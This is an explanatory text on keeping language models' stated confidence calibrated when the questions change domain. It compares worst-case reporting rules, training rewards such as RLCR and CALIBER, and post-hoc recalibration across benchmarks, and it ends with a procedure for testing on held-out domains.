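A developer may know only that accuracy on the new questions will be between 60% and 90%. One cautious policy is to choose the report with the lowest worst-case expected loss. If the model reports confidence q and its accuracy is p, the expected Brier loss is q² + p(1 − 2q), which falls as p rises whenever q is above one half. The worst case for such reports is therefore an accuracy of 60%, and the best report for that case is 0.6.

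Another policy is to minimize the worst *excess* loss, (q − p)². The excess is largest at the end of the range further from the report, so the best report is the midpoint, 0.75.

| Report | Loss if accuracy is 60% | Loss if accuracy is 90% | Worst excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2400 | 0.1800 | 0.0900 |
| 0.75 | 0.2625 | 0.1125 | 0.0225 |
| 0.9 | 0.3300 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove a general result behind the first policy. They define the entropy of a probability as the lowest expected loss available to someone who knows it, which is p(1 − p) for the Brier score used here. Under broad conditions, the report with the lowest worst-case loss is the possible probability with the highest entropy. If the possible probabilities range from 0.6 to 0.9, that report is 0.6,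 because it is closest to one half. The log score gives the same answer.

This policy reports the possible accuracy closest to one half, so it isn't always cautious. If accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, it reports 40%, the highest confidence in the range. It guards against questions with unpredictable outcomes, where the loss would be high whatever the system reported.

Grünwald and Dawid also extend their theorem to excess loss, which they call regret, by treating it as a loss itself. The best report is then the one that would be best for someone who assigned certain weights to the possible accuracies. Here 60% and 90% each get a weight of one half, which gives an average of 0.75. The log score gives a slightly higher report, about 0.76, because it penalizes the same misreport more heavily near 90% than near 60%.

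Excess loss is the better guide to appropriate hedging because it includes only the part of the loss that the report can change. A precautionary report of 0.6 has an excess loss of 0.09 if no shift occurs, and a report of 0.9 has the same excess loss if the full shift occurs. The excess loss for a report of 0.75 is never more than a quarter of that.

Grünwald and Dawid don't recommend worst-case reasoning and note that it has problems. One is that the answer depends on the ends of the range, however unlikely they are. If a far-fetched possibility extends the range down to 20%, the midpoint drops from 0.75 to 0.55. A developer who has evidence about the mix of questions should use that evidence, as in the example that led to 0.84.

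### Early evidence of both errors

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested image classifiers on pictures with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. They included temperature scaling, which divides a model's internal scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. When that number was chosen using undistorted pictures, the probabilities were well calibrated on similar pictures, but their expected calibration error (ECE) rose significantly as the distortion grew.

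Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks held up better under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Making one network bigger did not help. In a separate test, classifiers for handwritten digits gave confident predictions on pictures that contained no digits, under most methods.

Language models have shown the opposite error, underconfidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes classifiers that predict whether a language model knows the answer to a question. When trained only on trivia questions from TriviaQA, the larger classifiers were very well calibrated on that set but often poorly calibrated on others, where they were mostly underconfident. On Lambada, their confidence was uniformly low. More varied training data improved calibration but turned the underconfidence into overconfidence. Lowering all confidence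 figures on unfamiliar data would therefore have helped the image classifiers but made many of these reports worse.

### Training on one kind of question

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR, which rewards correctness minus the Brier loss, under distribution shift. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. To expose the model to different levels of uncertainty, they removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer each question from the training data. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

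| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On subjects absent from the training data, correctness-only training made the original model's calibration worse. Adding the Brier term gave less than half the calibration error of correctness-only training, without reducing accuracy. Results were similar for OLMo-2-7B, which had an ECE on the other sets of 0.20 with the Brier term and 0.48 without it.

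But an ECE of 0.21 is also seven times the 0.03 measured on HotpotQA, and it is high for anyone who has to act on the reports. That ratio exaggerates the effect of changing subject, because the 0.03 comes from ordinary HotpotQA questions with all the necessary paragraphs. On new questions from the modified mix used in training, the ECE was 0.08, and 0.21 is less than three times that. After the same training, Qwen3-8B had a lower ECE on the other sets (0.17) than on HotpotQA (0.23).

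The average hides errors in opposite directions. The next table gives results for each of the six sets. All figures except those in the third column are for the model trained on correctness minus Brier. The last column gives the Brier loss from always reporting that model's accuracy on the set as the confidence.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE, correctness only | ECE | Brier loss | Constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
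| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The model was right so rarely on SimpleQA that its ECE of 0.34 must come mostly from overconfidence, and right so often on CommonsenseQA that its ECE of 0.30 must come mostly from over-hedging. If all the error on each set ran in one direction, the model's average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. On that assumption, its confidence differed by only about 15 percentage points between the two sets, while its accuracy differed by 79.

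The model clearly beat the constant report only on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was close to its 62% on HotpotQA. The constant report has the benefit of hindsight, but comparing the model with it shows how much of the remaining loss comes from misjudging whole subjects. Within a subject, the model's reports still separated correct from incorrect answers about as well as they did on HotpotQA, with an average AUROC of 0.68 on the six sets compared with 0.69.

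The model trained only for correctness reported confidence between 85% and 100% on every question in every dataset. It appears to outperform the other methods on CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.09, because the questions happened to be easy enough for its accuracy to match its confidence. Damani and colleagues call this agreement spurious.

The choice of scoring rule had little effect on transfer. Replacing the Brier loss with the log loss gave the same ECE of 0.21 on the six sets, though accuracy was about three points lower. Without the written analysis of possible errors that the model produced before each report, the ECE was modestly higher, at 0.26. Asking the correctness-only model for such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

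A separate model trained to judge the answers had similar calibration. With the log loss, its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets. It was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in new subjects, with an AUROC of 0.58.

### Reporting before and after the reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) asks a model for its confidence both before and after it works on a problem, and has produced lower errors under shift. It trains the first report to match the share of the model's attempts at the question that are correct, and the second to match whether this particular answer is correct. Both reports are trained with squared error, alongside a reward for correctness.

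Every attempt at a question shares the same target for the early confidence figure, so the reward for that figure varies little between attempts and has much less effect on training than the other rewards. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained the figure alone for the first 400 of 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model, and for the first 100 steps in a 30-billion-parameter model.

All the training questions were maths problems with numerical answers. The model was tested on new problems of that kind, then on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table shows results for the later confidence figure, and the constant report is again set to the model's accuracy.

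| Model and test | ECE, correctness only | ECE, correctness minus Brier | ECE, CALIBER | Brier loss, CALIBER | Constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, maths | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| 30B, maths | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.150 |
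| 30B, GPQA | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

CALIBER had a lower ECE than either simpler reward in every row, and on TriviaQA it clearly beat the constant report at both sizes. Its 0.025 on GPQA may be partly luck. That test had only 198 questions, so the measured accuracy is uncertain by up to 3.5 percentage points.

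Both models hedged much more on SimpleQA than on maths, but they were still badly overconfident. They were right about 5% of the time, while their average confidence was probably about 35% for the smaller model and 45% for the larger. Another method in the comparison, which trains a single figure towards a mix of the two targets, did slightly better on SimpleQA at 30 billion parameters, with an ECE of 0.374.

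Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets to see whether the choice mattered. On maths, the swap slightly improved the smaller model's ECE, from 0.028 to 0.024, but made the larger model's much worse, from 0.022 to 0.087. On the other three tests, it made the ECE worse at both sizes, and the smaller model's ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.296 to 0.529. A developer who judged the smaller model by its ECE on maths alone would therefore have chosen the swapped version, which transfers less well.

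Finlay and colleagues suggest that the early figure leads the model to consider a question's subject, format and difficulty before it starts to reason. They haven't tested this explanation directly. The later figure responds only slightly to the finished answer. On the three unfamiliar tests, the smaller model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 when it was wrong.

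A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. One rival method asks for confidence only before the reasoning. The 30-billion-parameter model trained this way had an ECE of 0.023 on maths, almost as good as CALIBER's, but an AUROC of 0.508. Its accuracy was 82.8% on maths, 61.4% on GPQA, 62.1% on TriviaQA and 4.9% on SimpleQA. In each case the ECE equals the gap between that accuracy and about 80%, so the model apparently reported about 80% whatever the subject.

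That method simplifies one by Li and colleagues, which also asks for confidence before the answer. The full version applies the confidence reward only to the part of the reply that states the confidence, and it transferred far better. After training on maths alone, Qwen2.5-3B's ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions. The simplified version's failure is therefore weak evidence against asking for confidence first.

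### Corrections that belong to one domain

Recalibration can fail under shift in the same way training can. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, measured this across languages and tasks with nine reasoning models. Their method needs no answer key. A model answers each question twice, and a program records whether the answers agree. The program then fits a curve that converts a confidence signal into the chance of agreement, which it uses as the confidence.

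They applied the curve to the probabilities a model gives to the text of its reply and to a score trained on the model's internal activations. They fitted each correction on one set of questions and tested it either on new questions from the same set or on a different set. To test transfer between languages, they divided maths problems in eight languages into groups, such as Romance and non-Romance, then fitted the correction on one group and tested it on another. The figures are average expected calibration errors (ECEs).

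| Confidence signal | Maths, same set | Maths, other set | General questions, same set | General questions, other set | Other language group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.398 | 0.175 |
| Text probabilities, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 | 0.135 |
| Text probabilities, corrected | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.081 |
| Trained score, corrected | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.076 |
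| Agreement among 100 answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 | 0.045 |

On maths, correcting the text probabilities cut their error by more than half when the questions came from the same set, but increased it when they came from another set. The trained score worsened less when the set changed, and both corrections still helped on general questions and across language groups. Stated confidence and the agreement among 100 answers use no fitted correction, so their errors hardly differ between the same-set and other-set columns.

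The language column shows that a correction from one group of languages can still help in another. But the averages combine all eight languages, so they can't be used to tell whether models hedge enough in the languages they handle worst.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, found a sharper contrast for the probabilities that Llama-3.1 gives to multiple-choice answers. The ECE was 0.178 without correction, 0.022 with a temperature fitted on the same kind of question, and 0.251 with a temperature from a different domain. Across the four models they tested, the temperature from a different domain worsened calibration in two and improved it in two. Moon's recalibration of abstention thresholds had similarly unpredictable results when transferred between TriviaQA and PopQA.

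Jin and colleagues propose training the model to spread its probabilities more evenly while still fitting the training answers. Training four models this way on PopQA lowered their average calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.085 to 0.067. The error halved for Mistral-7B but didn't fall for OLMo-2-7B. The method encourages hedging in general, so it should help overconfident models but may harm those that already hedge too much.

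### A test procedure

A random sample of held-back questions can't reveal these failures, because it has the same mix of subjects as the training data. A better test has four steps:

1. Set aside whole domains before any training or tuning. These can be subjects, languages or answer formats, and at least one should be much harder than the training questions and one much easier.
2. Choose the prompt, the scale, the version of the model and any correction using the other domains only.
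3. For each held-out domain, publish the number of questions, the accuracy, the average confidence, the average loss and the loss from a constant report at that accuracy.
4. Compare the fall in average confidence with the fall in accuracy.

Suppose accuracy falls from 90% on familiar questions to 60% in a new domain, while average confidence falls from 90% to 85%. Confidence has dropped 5 points when it should have dropped 30. Wang and colleagues' maths model had the same fault on a harder maths test. In an easier domain, confidence that rises less than accuracy is a sign of over-hedging.

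Separate results for each dataset matter because overconfidence on one can cancel underconfidence on another in the average. On the estimates above, the model that Damani and colleagues trained reported average confidence of about 46% on SimpleQA, where it was 12% accurate, and about 61% on CommonsenseQA, where it was 91% accurate. With equal numbers of questions from each, its average confidence would be about 54% and its accuracy about 52%, so it would look almost perfectly calibrated.

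Within a domain, a model's average confidence can match its accuracy even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Comparison with the constant report reveals this failure. The sample also has to be large enough, because with about 200 questions a gap of a few percentage points between accuracy and average confidence may be due to chance.

The results can also supply the range for a worst-case report. If answers reported at 90% are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time in three held-out domains, a developer who expects more domains like these, but doesn't know which, could replace 90% with 75%, the midpoint of that range. If a program can recognize the domain, it should use that domain's figure instead.

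For ordinary use, the developer needs to sample real questions and have people mark the answers. Where marking is too expensive, a drop in agreement between repeated answers can serve as a warning. Zollo and colleagues give the example of a maths tutor on a phone that either answers a pupil or refers the question to a teacher. But they warn that a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, so some of the consistent answers need marking too.
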